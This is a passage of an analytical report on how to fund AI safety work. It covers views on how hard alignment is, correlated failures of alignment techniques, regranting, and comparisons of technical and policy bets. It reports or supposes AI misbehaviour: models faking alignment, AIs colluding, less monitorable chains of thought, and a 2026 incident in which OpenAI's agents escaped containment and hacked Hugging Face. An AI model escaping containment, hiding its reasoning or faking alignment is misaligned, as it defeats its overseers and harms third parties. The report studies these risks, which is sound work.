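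Two of Anthropic's alignment researchers have since given their views on where the evidence points. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike was more optimistic than he had ever been. Anthropic has one AI try to provoke another into misbehaving while a third judges the results, and by this measure its models improved a lot during 2025. Leike thinks people only need to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do the rest, including aligning a superintelligence. This corresponds roughly to level 5.

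Evan Hubinger wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that the evidence had done little to rule out the harder levels. In early 2024 he had estimated a 20–25% chance that training AI to pursue goals over long periods would cause a catastrophic problem, the highest of three dangers he considered. This danger still worried him most, because developers had done little such training yet. He had become less worried that learning to predict text would by itself make models misaligned, and lowered his estimate for that danger from 5–10% to 1–5%.

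The AI publication Transformer reports in *No, alignment isn't solved* that both think the crucial difficulty, which remains untested, will be overseeing systems smarter than people. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, a reply to Hubinger, argues that even if the problem were that easy, humanity would probably still die unless governments and AI developers took the risk of extinction more seriously.

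Geoffrey Irving, then chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, described two extreme possibilities in an October 2025 talk. *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, Edmund Lau's write-up of the talk, calls them Adversaria and Basinland. In Adversaria, a capable AI will find and exploit any gap in its developers' defences, so a partial solution may be dangerous because it creates false confidence. In Basinland, training that begins close enough to good behaviour will tend to move towards it, and developers can combine partial solutions. Irving recommends techniques that would help in either world, and research to find out which one we are in.

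He estimates that people have put only a few thousand person-years into alignment research, most of them on a handful of approaches. One new idea can transform a field, as happened when cryptographers realised that some calculations are easy to do but hard to reverse. The Alignment Project, which he helped to start, therefore funds "many disparate bets" in fields such as economics and learning theory. If they all fail, that could still be evidence that alignment is hard, which would matter to governments.

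Growth in funding also prompted a more sweeping call for uncorrelated bets in 2026. The argument is that a funder with little money mainly has to avoid backing the wrong projects, but one with plenty is more likely to miss good projects that don't fit its usual criteria. The well-funded funder should therefore support people with very different ideas of what a solution would be, and judge them after six to twelve months instead of expecting a full justification in advance. Suggestions range from citizens' assemblies to mindfulness training for AI safety researchers.

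With diminishing returns, expected-value reasoning supports spreading money across approaches, contrary to this call's claim that it concentrates money in a few. A larger budget doesn't always call for more variety. If returns follow a square root, the 69–31 split is best at any budget size. More money is a reason for more variety when it lets a funder pay for approaches that need a large minimum to get started, or when familiar approaches can't use more of it well.

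### Different techniques that fail together

A portfolio of safety techniques can be less varied than it looks. Developers increasingly plan to use several techniques at once, so that if one fails, another may still prevent harm. Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that the benefit depends on whether the techniques fail under the same conditions. With ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if they always fail together.

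There are many possibilities in between. In the third column below, there is a 5% chance of a condition that defeats every technique, and all the other failures are independent:

| Techniques in use | All fail, if failures are independent | All fail, if half of each technique's failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 5.0% |

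With shared failures, the third technique adds very little and the next seven add practically nothing.

Dung and Mai studied seven techniques:

- Human feedback: people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated behaviour more common.
- AI feedback: another AI gives the ratings, following written principles.
- Weak-to-strong training: a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.
- Debate: two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge.
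- Representation engineering: researchers find and alter patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty.
- Scientist AI: developers build a system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals.
- Iterated amplification: a person divides a hard task among weaker AIs, then uses the combined result to train a stronger one.

They chose seven general conditions under which a technique might fail, and used published research and their own reasoning to judge whether each condition threatened each technique:

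| Condition | Techniques it threatens | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Safety costs more than developers will pay | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early to pretend to be aligned | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | Iterated amplification |
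| AIs collude with each other | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI, iterated amplification |
| Training on a narrow bad task causes widespread misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Checking work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI | None |

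(Iterated amplification is unclear in two rows because the paper's table and text disagree about it.)

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are all cheap to add to current models, but the same five conditions could make all three fail. A funder who backs one team working on each therefore gets little more protection than from a single grant. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of these problems, but they cost so much that companies probably won't adopt them, though Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might.

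They also recommend research on combining debate with representation engineering, because at least one of the two holds up under six of the seven conditions. Neither holds up under the seventh, because both depend on good behaviour carrying over to new situations. Nobody had shown that debate works in a leading model, so its cost was uncertain.

A technique that often fails can therefore be a better addition than a more reliable one. Suppose the technique in use fails 10% of the time. Adding one that fails 8% of the time, and only when the existing one does, lowers the chance that both fail to 8%. Adding one that fails 40% of the time, but independently, lowers it to 4%.

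These judgments come from theory, not from experiments testing whether the techniques fail together. Counting conditions also ignores how likely they are, and one likely condition can matter more than five unlikely ones. Dung and Mai left out monitoring, safety testing and governance approaches, such as AI control, which they consider promising additions because they work so differently from these techniques.

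AI could also make researchers' mistakes more correlated. A reader of Leike's post argued that human science corrects itself because separate groups make different errors and criticise one another. If copies of one model do most alignment research, they may all make the same subtle mistake, and none will notice it. Funding many laboratories would then provide less variety than it appears, unless some used different models or relied more on people.

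### What a single donor should add

The 69–31 split is the best one for the whole field, not for each donor. Suppose the field will spend $90 million without a particular donor, $80 million on research for the easy scenario and $10 million on research for the hard one. She has another $10 million to give. If the full $100 million, spent on the right kind of research, would reduce the risk by one unit, her options are:

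| What the donor does | Expected effect of the whole field | Effect of her gift |
|---|---|---|
| Gives nothing | 0.663 | 0 |
| Gives everything to the easy scenario | 0.696 | 0.033 |
| Splits her gift 69–31 | 0.704 | 0.041 |
| Gives everything to the hard scenario | 0.716 | 0.052 |

She should put all her money into the neglected research, even though she thinks the other scenario is more likely. She would have reason to split her gifts only after giving about $26 million.

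A funder as large as Coefficient Giving can't simply look for gaps that others have left, because its own decisions largely determine what goes unfunded. Smaller donors can respond to those decisions, but if several notice the same gap and don't talk to one another, they may together give it more money than it needs.

A researcher can't divide her career the way a donor divides a budget, so she should consider both which research is neglected and what she does well. In this example, an extra dollar or hour is worth about 1.9 times as much in the neglected research, so someone who is three times as productive in the crowded research should stay there.

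### Varying the judges

All these calculations use one person's probabilities, and a funder whose staff share a blind spot will miss the same projects every year. One remedy is worldview diversification, or giving separate budgets to several sets of beliefs or values. Coefficient Giving does this across causes, with portfolios for global health, global catastrophic risks, scientific progress and work that includes animals. No measurement can settle how much a hen's suffering should count compared with a person's, so there is no obvious way to combine everyone's views into a single ranking.

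People in AI safety mostly disagree about facts, such as how hard alignment is, and a funder can average their estimates. Suppose two judges are equally likely to be right, but one thinks alignment is easy and the other thinks it is hard. The funder can make two of four grants. Grant A is worth 9 units if alignment is easy and 1 if it is hard, grant B is the reverse, and grants C and D are each worth 6 units either way. If each judge controls half the budget, they choose A and B, which together are worth 10 units in either scenario. A funder that averages their estimates chooses C and D, which together are worth 12.

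The case for separate budgets is stronger when the judges know about different projects, because a committee can't average its members' views on a proposal it has never seen. This is the main idea behind regranting. Manifund argues that every grantmaker's view is limited by their contacts, location and expertise, and that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional's last $100,000. This applies the argument from diminishing returns to judges instead of research.

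Manifund's 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025. For 2026, it proposed either a similar programme, as a minimum, or a $5 million one in which 15 proven regrantors would start with $200,000 each and 20 others with $50,000. It adds money for regrantors who make exciting grants. Its favourite examples include $2,500 for Neuronpedia and $38,000 for ChinaTalk, and it was the first outside funder of both. DeepMind and Anthropic now use Neuronpedia's tools for studying the inside of AI models, and ChinaTalk has grown from a part-time publication to a team of five. These examples come from an appeal for donations, but they show that regrantors can find projects a large foundation might never hear about.

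The judges may be less varied than their number suggests. Manifund says many of its best regrantors have worked at AI companies. Hubinger, for instance, helped fund Timaeus, Apollo Research and ChinaTalk. People who work in the same few companies and know the same researchers will make some of the same mistakes. If the judges are independent, however, the unilateralist's curse becomes a bigger problem.

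Krakovna mentioned rejecting poor proposals and then holding a lottery among the rest, as a way to rely less on anyone's taste. This makes sense if reviewers can recognise bad work but can't reliably tell good work from excellent. If they can make that distinction reliably, a lottery would waste money.

Diminishing returns don't justify funding a weak project just because nobody else is trying it, though critics often object that variety can become an excuse for doing so. In the two-scenario example, if the available research for the hard scenario were only a tenth as effective as assumed, the best share of effort for that scenario would fall from 31% to about 0.4%. An applicant who appeals to variety should therefore be able to name a scenario in which the project would help, and explain why it would do more good there than the work the funder already supports.

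Checking results after a year would catch some weak projects, but it could also make regrantors' choices more alike. Manifund counts later funding from larger organisations as one sign of a good grant. If regrantors who predict what those organisations will fund get bigger budgets, the programme will gradually fund more of what the large funders would have chosen anyway.

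## Technical and policy work compared as bets

Of the four invented grants, the speculative theory had the highest expected value and the testing tool had the lowest, and both are technical. Because the numbers are invented, a funder can't use them to choose which field to support. But anyone who calls one field the surer bet has to specify which of its projects and which of the four senses of safety they mean.

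### How each field does in the four senses

Technical projects are more likely to achieve their own goals, partly because fewer people have to agree. A laboratory needs good researchers, enough computing power and access to a model. A bill needs a sponsor, majorities in committee and in both chambers, and a governor's signature. If each of these five steps has an 80% chance, the bill has a 33% chance of becoming law, while the researchers might have a 90% chance of finishing their experiments.

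The gap can disappear when we compare the projects' chances of reducing the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the researchers' method works on much more capable models, and then a 50% chance that companies adopt it. The overall chance is 90% × 40% × 50%, or 18%. If there is a 55% chance that the new law is strict enough and well enough enforced to matter, the bill's overall chance is also 18%. Technical work looks surer than it is because most of its obstacles come after the researchers have published, while most of the bill's obstacles come in public, before it passes.

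It is hard to say whether technical or policy work is less likely to do harm. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that better alignment techniques could speed up AI development and make misuse more damaging. A model that reliably obeys its users will also obey malicious ones. Policy work can slow down careful developers while reckless ones carry on elsewhere, or turn politicians against AI safety. Researchers can't take back a technique once it is widely known. Legislators can repair a bad law, but they may take years to do so.

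Technical work has much more data behind it than policy work. Researchers can run a thousand trials on a current model, though the results may be a poor guide to later models. Campaigners can't rerun a vote, and the earlier campaigns they could learn from had different outcomes. Coefficient Giving describes one for housing reform that won major changes and one for pandemic preparedness that mostly failed.

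Policy work seems useful in more scenarios than technical work, at least for the field as a whole. If alignment is hard, laws could delay dangerous AI, and if it is easy, laws could still stop people from misusing AI. But these would be different laws, so a funder who pays for only one is making about as narrow a bet as one who funds a single alignment technique. A state law also covers only the companies within the state's reach, whereas a good technique works in any country.

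### The case for technical work

Quick, measurable results make it easier to learn from mistakes. Suppose a research team can test a new method every three months, while a campaign can put one bill a year before a legislature, and each attempt has a 10% chance of success. Over three years, the team makes 12 attempts and has a 72% chance of at least one success, while the campaign makes three and has a 27% chance. The team also finds out sooner if it is wasting money.

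Companies can adopt a technique without waiting for a law, especially if it improves their products. Training on human ratings, for example, makes models more useful and better behaved.

The best reply is that better techniques may not be what AI safety lacks. Casper compares AI with nuclear technology, which engineers have already made almost perfectly obedient to its users. Power stations reliably produce electricity, and bombs reliably destroy cities. The danger of nuclear war remains because of institutions. He thinks that if AI causes a catastrophe, the people responsible will almost certainly not have been following the best safety practices of the time.

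Steven Byrnes, who works on technical alignment, used an example from biology to answer Casper's essay in the comments. Scientists have studied potential pandemic viruses under inadequate precautions even though better ones exist, but that doesn't mean inventing the better ones was a waste of time. Some people have to develop good practices and make them cheap, while others get laboratories to use them.

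This is a convincing defence of having a technical field. It is less useful to a funder deciding where to give another million dollars, because AI companies already pay for a good deal of safety research, and they probably fund the techniques they are most likely to adopt. If only a philanthropist will pay for a technique, that may be because no company wants it, in which case it is less likely to be adopted. A technical grant can therefore look like a very safe bet but have little marginal effect.

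### Dickens's case for policy

Michael Dickens, who spent three months reviewing the field for Rethink Priorities in 2025, chose policy advocacy over technical research mainly because advocacy is neglected. A safety measure reduces risk only if companies or governments adopt it. By the quick estimates in his report's summary, work on getting measures adopted receives less than 10% as much money as research. Dickens also cites Jason Green-Lowe's estimate, based on LinkedIn data, that researchers outnumber advocates three to one within AI governance.

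Dickens's other reason is that alignment has poor prospects. He thinks people understand the problem well enough to be fairly confident that they are nowhere near solving it, while it is less clear what it would take to get good regulation. In 2024 California's legislature passed an ambitious AI safety bill, SB 1047, and only the governor's veto stopped it. Dickens took this as a sign that a win was not far away. AI regulation was also popular with the public, though not in Congress or the Trump administration.

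Dickens recommends policy work, the bet with the less certain odds. He considers both approaches unlikely to prevent extinction, and he is more hopeful about policy partly because nobody knows how hard it is. Someone averse to ambiguity could start from the same facts and choose technical work. If his argument is right, advocacy has a higher marginal effect than technical work, but it may still be unlikely to work.

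Two months later, Dickens (2025) wrote in *Where I Am Donating in 2025* that he saw no feasible plan. He preferred to campaign for a global ban on unsafe AI because it seemed less bad than anything else he had heard of, though he admitted he had no strong argument for this. He put the probability of doom at around 50%. In the threshold model, extra variance neither helps nor hurts at that point, so his case for this long shot has to rest on the campaign's expected effect rather than on the world being far behind.

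The effect may not be so large. Dickens did not seriously try to measure how much money each field receives, and a field can be short of money because people have found it hard to use well. Leike, who works on the problem at Anthropic, is also far more optimistic about alignment. This disagreement matters a great deal in one donor's rough model from 2024. With invented inputs, policy was about three times as cost-effective as technical research, and with somewhat more pessimistic inputs, it was more than 1,000 times as cost-effective. But technical research was more cost-effective if there was close to an even chance of solving alignment without government help.

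Advocacy can also backfire. Dickens believes that talk of AI's importance has already encouraged people to build it. But laws don't get passed without advocacy, so he considers some of this risk unavoidable. When he studied protests, he found that peaceful ones increased public support. He infers that milder advocacy is unlikely to backfire, though he has no direct evidence for that.

### Should donors pay for lobbying?

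In 2026 the argument from neglect took a more specific form, that individual donors should give less to research charities and more to political advocacy. American law limits how much lobbying an ordinary charity, called a 501(c)(3), can do. A 501(c)(4) organisation can lobby as much as it likes, but its donors get no tax deduction and many foundations can't easily support it. Supporters of the idea point to what each side spent on federal lobbying in 2025:

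| Organisation | Federal lobbying in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Eleven large technology companies together | More than $105 million |
| Nvidia | $4.95 million |
| OpenAI | $2.99 million |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $310,000 |

The Action Fund is, on this account, the biggest AI safety group of its kind. The ratio of more than 300 to 1 makes the gap look too large, because the technology companies also lobby about taxes, competition law and many other things. OpenAI, a fairer comparison, spent almost ten times as much as the Action Fund. Anthropic has given $20 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. On the other side, a political fund called Leading the Future has $125 million and is heavily funded by OpenAI's president.

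Being heavily outspent isn't in itself a good reason to spend more. Suppose each side's chance of winning a vote equals its share of the total spending. Another $1 million for the safety side would then have these effects:

| Safety side already spends | Industry spends | Rise in the safety side's chance |
|---|---|---|
| $0.31 million | $105 million | 0.9 percentage points |
| $20 million | $105 million | 0.7 percentage points |
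| $0.31 million | $10 million | 8.6 percentage points |

The first million is worth only slightly more than the twenty-first, but a first million spent against a weaker opponent is worth about nine times as much as one spent against a stronger opponent. If lobbying works anything like this, a donor should look for issues that industry cares little about or on which companies disagree. The model is crude because it leaves out that legislators also listen to voters and that companies may respond to a new opponent by spending more.

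The tax deduction also favors charity. A donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million in cash to a charity saves about $341,000 in federal tax. For the same after-tax cost, the donor could fund about $659,000 of lobbying, which isn't deductible. The lobbying would have to do roughly 1.5 times as much good per dollar to be the better use of the money, and the donor will find it hard to tell whether it does, because lobbyists do much of their work in private.

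A neglected field may have no jobs for a researcher. One British lobbyist with five or six years' experience who wanted to move into AI safety had seen only one or two suitable openings in the previous year. Someone who retrains because policy is short of people may have to wait until donors pay for more posts.

### The range within each field

Among the invented grants, the testing tool is more than 20 times as likely to have an effect as the speculative theory, and the incident-report bill is ten times as likely as the moratorium campaign. But the tool is only 1.5 times as likely as the bill, and the moratorium only 1.5 times as likely as the theory. A funder who wants a project that will probably work therefore learns much more from knowing whether it is incremental than from knowing whether it is technical.

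The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has backed long shots in both technical and policy work. Its early theoretical work helped found alignment research. MIRI now holds that human survival depends on delaying superintelligence for as long as necessary, and it wants governments to build systems for shutting down advanced AI projects. Its very pessimistic view of the default outcome explains these choices better than a preference for one field would. Someone who thinks ordinary measures may be enough, as Karnofsky did, could reasonably support either better tests or a reporting rule.

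Modest and ambitious projects in the same field can also help or hinder each other. Dickens doubts that softer regulation can prevent extinction, but he supports it because mandatory reporting and whistleblower protection would expose dangerous behaviour, and monitoring computing power would make it easier to shut AI systems down later.

Suppose passing the incident-report bill would raise the moratorium campaign's chance of having an effect by one percentage point. The bill has a 60% chance of passing and the moratorium's effect is worth 300 units, so this adds 0.6 × 1% × 300, or 1.8 units, to the bill's 6.5. If politicians lose interest in AI after passing one law on it, the chance might instead fall by a percentage point, reducing the bill's value by 1.8 units. Dickens looked briefly at the history of regulation and got the impression that weak rules lead to strong ones more often than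 not, though he also found cases where they didn't.

Technical projects can also help or hinder each other. A better test can show theorists which of their ideas fail, or convince a company that it doesn't need a theory.

### The laws of 2025 and 2026

A year after the veto of SB 1047, California enacted a narrower bill, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act. It requires certain developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The law covers models that take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* adds that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have extra duties, and that the main provisions took effect in January 2026, three months after the governor signed the bill.

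New York and Illinois (SB 315) followed with their own laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In September 2026 California also passed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent audits of AI systems, and AB 1405, which sets up a register of auditors.

These results should raise a funder's estimate of the odds that a modest state law will pass, but we can't say by how much without also counting the bills that failed. The odds also depend on what the campaign asks for. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that SB 53 became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry and lost safety and liability provisions. Campaigners can often improve their chance of winning by asking for less, but this is worthwhile only if the weaker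 law still reduces the risk.

In July 2026, an incident showed one limit of SB 53, California's AI safety law. OpenAI's agents broke out of the environment meant to contain them and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state said this didn't meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The public found out anyway. But near misses may be the best warning officials get, and officials can't count on learning from them if companies don't have to report them.

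SB 53 may still be worth a lot if it leads to better laws. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, describes how governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people unprotected if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices, makes them disclose evidence and gives public bodies a role in checking it. Singer and colleagues regard the law as a first step, and say California still needs to make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents.

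If that is right, much of the law's effect on catastrophic risk depends on laws that don't exist yet. California has begun to plan some. In November 2026 it published recommendations for safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers, and emergency response, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026).

A voluntary agreement is easier to get than any of these laws. At the end of September 2026, top AI executives met President Trump to endorse a federal approach that favours self-regulation over government oversight, as Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes. Six companies signed a legally unenforceable accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The effort to get an agreement succeeded when they signed, but its effect on risk is still uncertain. The accord could reduce the risk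 if the auditors find serious faults and the companies act on their findings, or increase it if politicians treat the accord as a reason not to pass laws. Better evidence will come when an auditor objects to a profitable release and the company has to decide whether to delay it.

### Two technical results from 2026

In August 2026 Anthropic published a study of automated alignment researchers, which are AI agents that do alignment research. If these agents can make progress on problems whose answers people can check, Leike's plan of handing the work to a trustworthy AI looks more feasible. But people will eventually need help with problems whose answers they can't check, such as whether a system smarter than they are is deceiving them. Success on checkable problems is weak evidence that agents can solve those. Agents that are good at research might also help build more capable AI sooner,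 which could increase the risk even if their alignment work is sound.

The following month OpenAI reported that its models' chains of thought had become less monitorable. A chain of thought is the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Developers can read it, or have another model read it, for signs that the model intends to misbehave. The work succeeded as measurement because it warned people of a weakness, but the result is bad news for safety plans that depend on reading this text. The finding doesn't show whether any model is actually hiding a dangerous plan, or whether other safeguards would catch it.

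A technical method can lose much of its value when developers change how they build models, even if the research was sound. Laws usually last longer, but their definitions can go out of date. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, SB 53 won't cover those models unless legislators change the threshold.

### Must both fields succeed?

Suppose technical work has a 50% chance of success and policy work has a 20% chance. A grant can raise either chance by five percentage points, at the same cost. If success in one field is independent of success in the other, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is:

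| What the funder does | Both fields must succeed | Either field is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no grant | 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% | 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 60% |
| Raises technical work to 55% | 0.55 × 0.2 = 11% | 1 − 0.45 × 0.8 = 64% |
| Raises policy work to 25% | 0.5 × 0.25 = 12.5% | 1 − 0.5 × 0.75 = 62.5% |

If technical and policy work must both succeed, progress in one is useful only when the other succeeds, so the money should go to the field that is less likely to succeed. If success in either is enough, progress in one is useful only when the other fails, so the money should go to the field that is more likely to succeed.

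A funder might not know which case she is in. Let q be her probability that both fields must succeed. With these numbers, the policy grant is worth 2.5 percentage points in either case, and the technical grant is worth 4 − 3q points. She should choose policy if q is above one half.

People in AI safety disagree about this. *Architects of Our Own Demise*, a 2023 post by a writer called Roko, argued that humanity needs both. Even if technical work produced AI systems that were honest and controllable, they could still displace people economically, politically and militarily in a world with as much conflict as ours. (Roko later added a note about having changed their mind significantly.)

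Commenter Max H replied that either would mostly be enough, because a world with competent global governance could agree not to build such AI, and researchers who could make it do exactly what they wanted would probably choose something good. Another commenter didn't want to trust whoever was in control to turn down almost unlimited power. Nathan Helm-Burger expected people to get only imperfect versions of both, and doubted that partial success in one field would be enough. Max H also thought people should pursue both in practice.

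In his reply to Casper, Byrnes combined the two views. He thinks humanity must either never build superintelligence, or else develop adequate safety practices and get everyone relevant to follow them. He considers all three very hard. Suppose the chances are 5% for never building it, 50% for adequate practices and 20% for compliance. The total chance of avoiding extinction is then 1 − 0.95 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.2), or 14.5%. Five extra percentage points would add:

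- about 1 point to the total if they went to safety practices,
- about 2.4 points if they went to compliance, and
- 4.5 points if they went to never building superintelligence.

The assumption of equal cost is hardest to believe in the last case, because the funder would have to double the chance of a permanent worldwide ban.

Casper thinks alignment techniques are more likely than not already good enough. If the chance of technical success were close to 100%, further technical work could add almost nothing. If overall success also required good policy, raising the chance of policy success by five percentage points would raise the overall chance by nearly five points.

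The assumption that the two fields succeed independently is doubtful too, since a policy that delayed dangerous AI would give researchers more time. Suppose technical work has a 90% chance of success if policy succeeds and a 40% chance if it fails, which still averages 50%. The policy grant is then worth 4.5 points instead of 2.5 if both fields must succeed, and 3 points if either is enough. The technical grant is still worth 1 point in the first case and 4 in the second. Technical work can also help policy, for instance by giving legislators a convincing demonstration of a danger.

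### What each attitude recommends

A funder's attitude to risk doesn't settle the choice between the two fields until she adds some factual beliefs:

| Attitude | What it recommends | The factual belief it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | The grant that lowers the probability of a catastrophe most, even if it will probably fail | How much the next dollar improves each field's chances, and whether both fields must succeed |
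| Outcome risk aversion | The same grant, if survival and catastrophe are the only outcomes that matter; otherwise, extra weight on preventing the worst futures | Whether humanity could survive into a terrible future, and which projects make that more or less likely |
| Difference-making risk aversion | A modest project with a fair chance of helping and little chance of harm, such as the incident-report bill | How likely each project is to achieve nothing or backfire |
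| Ambiguity aversion, applied to one's own contribution | A project with well-evidenced odds, such as a law with close precedents or a test that has worked on several generations of models | Whether earlier laws and current models are a good guide to what would prevent a catastrophe |
| Diversification | Some of both fields for a very large funder, and whatever others have neglected for a small one | How quickly returns diminish, what other funders are doing, and whether the projects would fail together |
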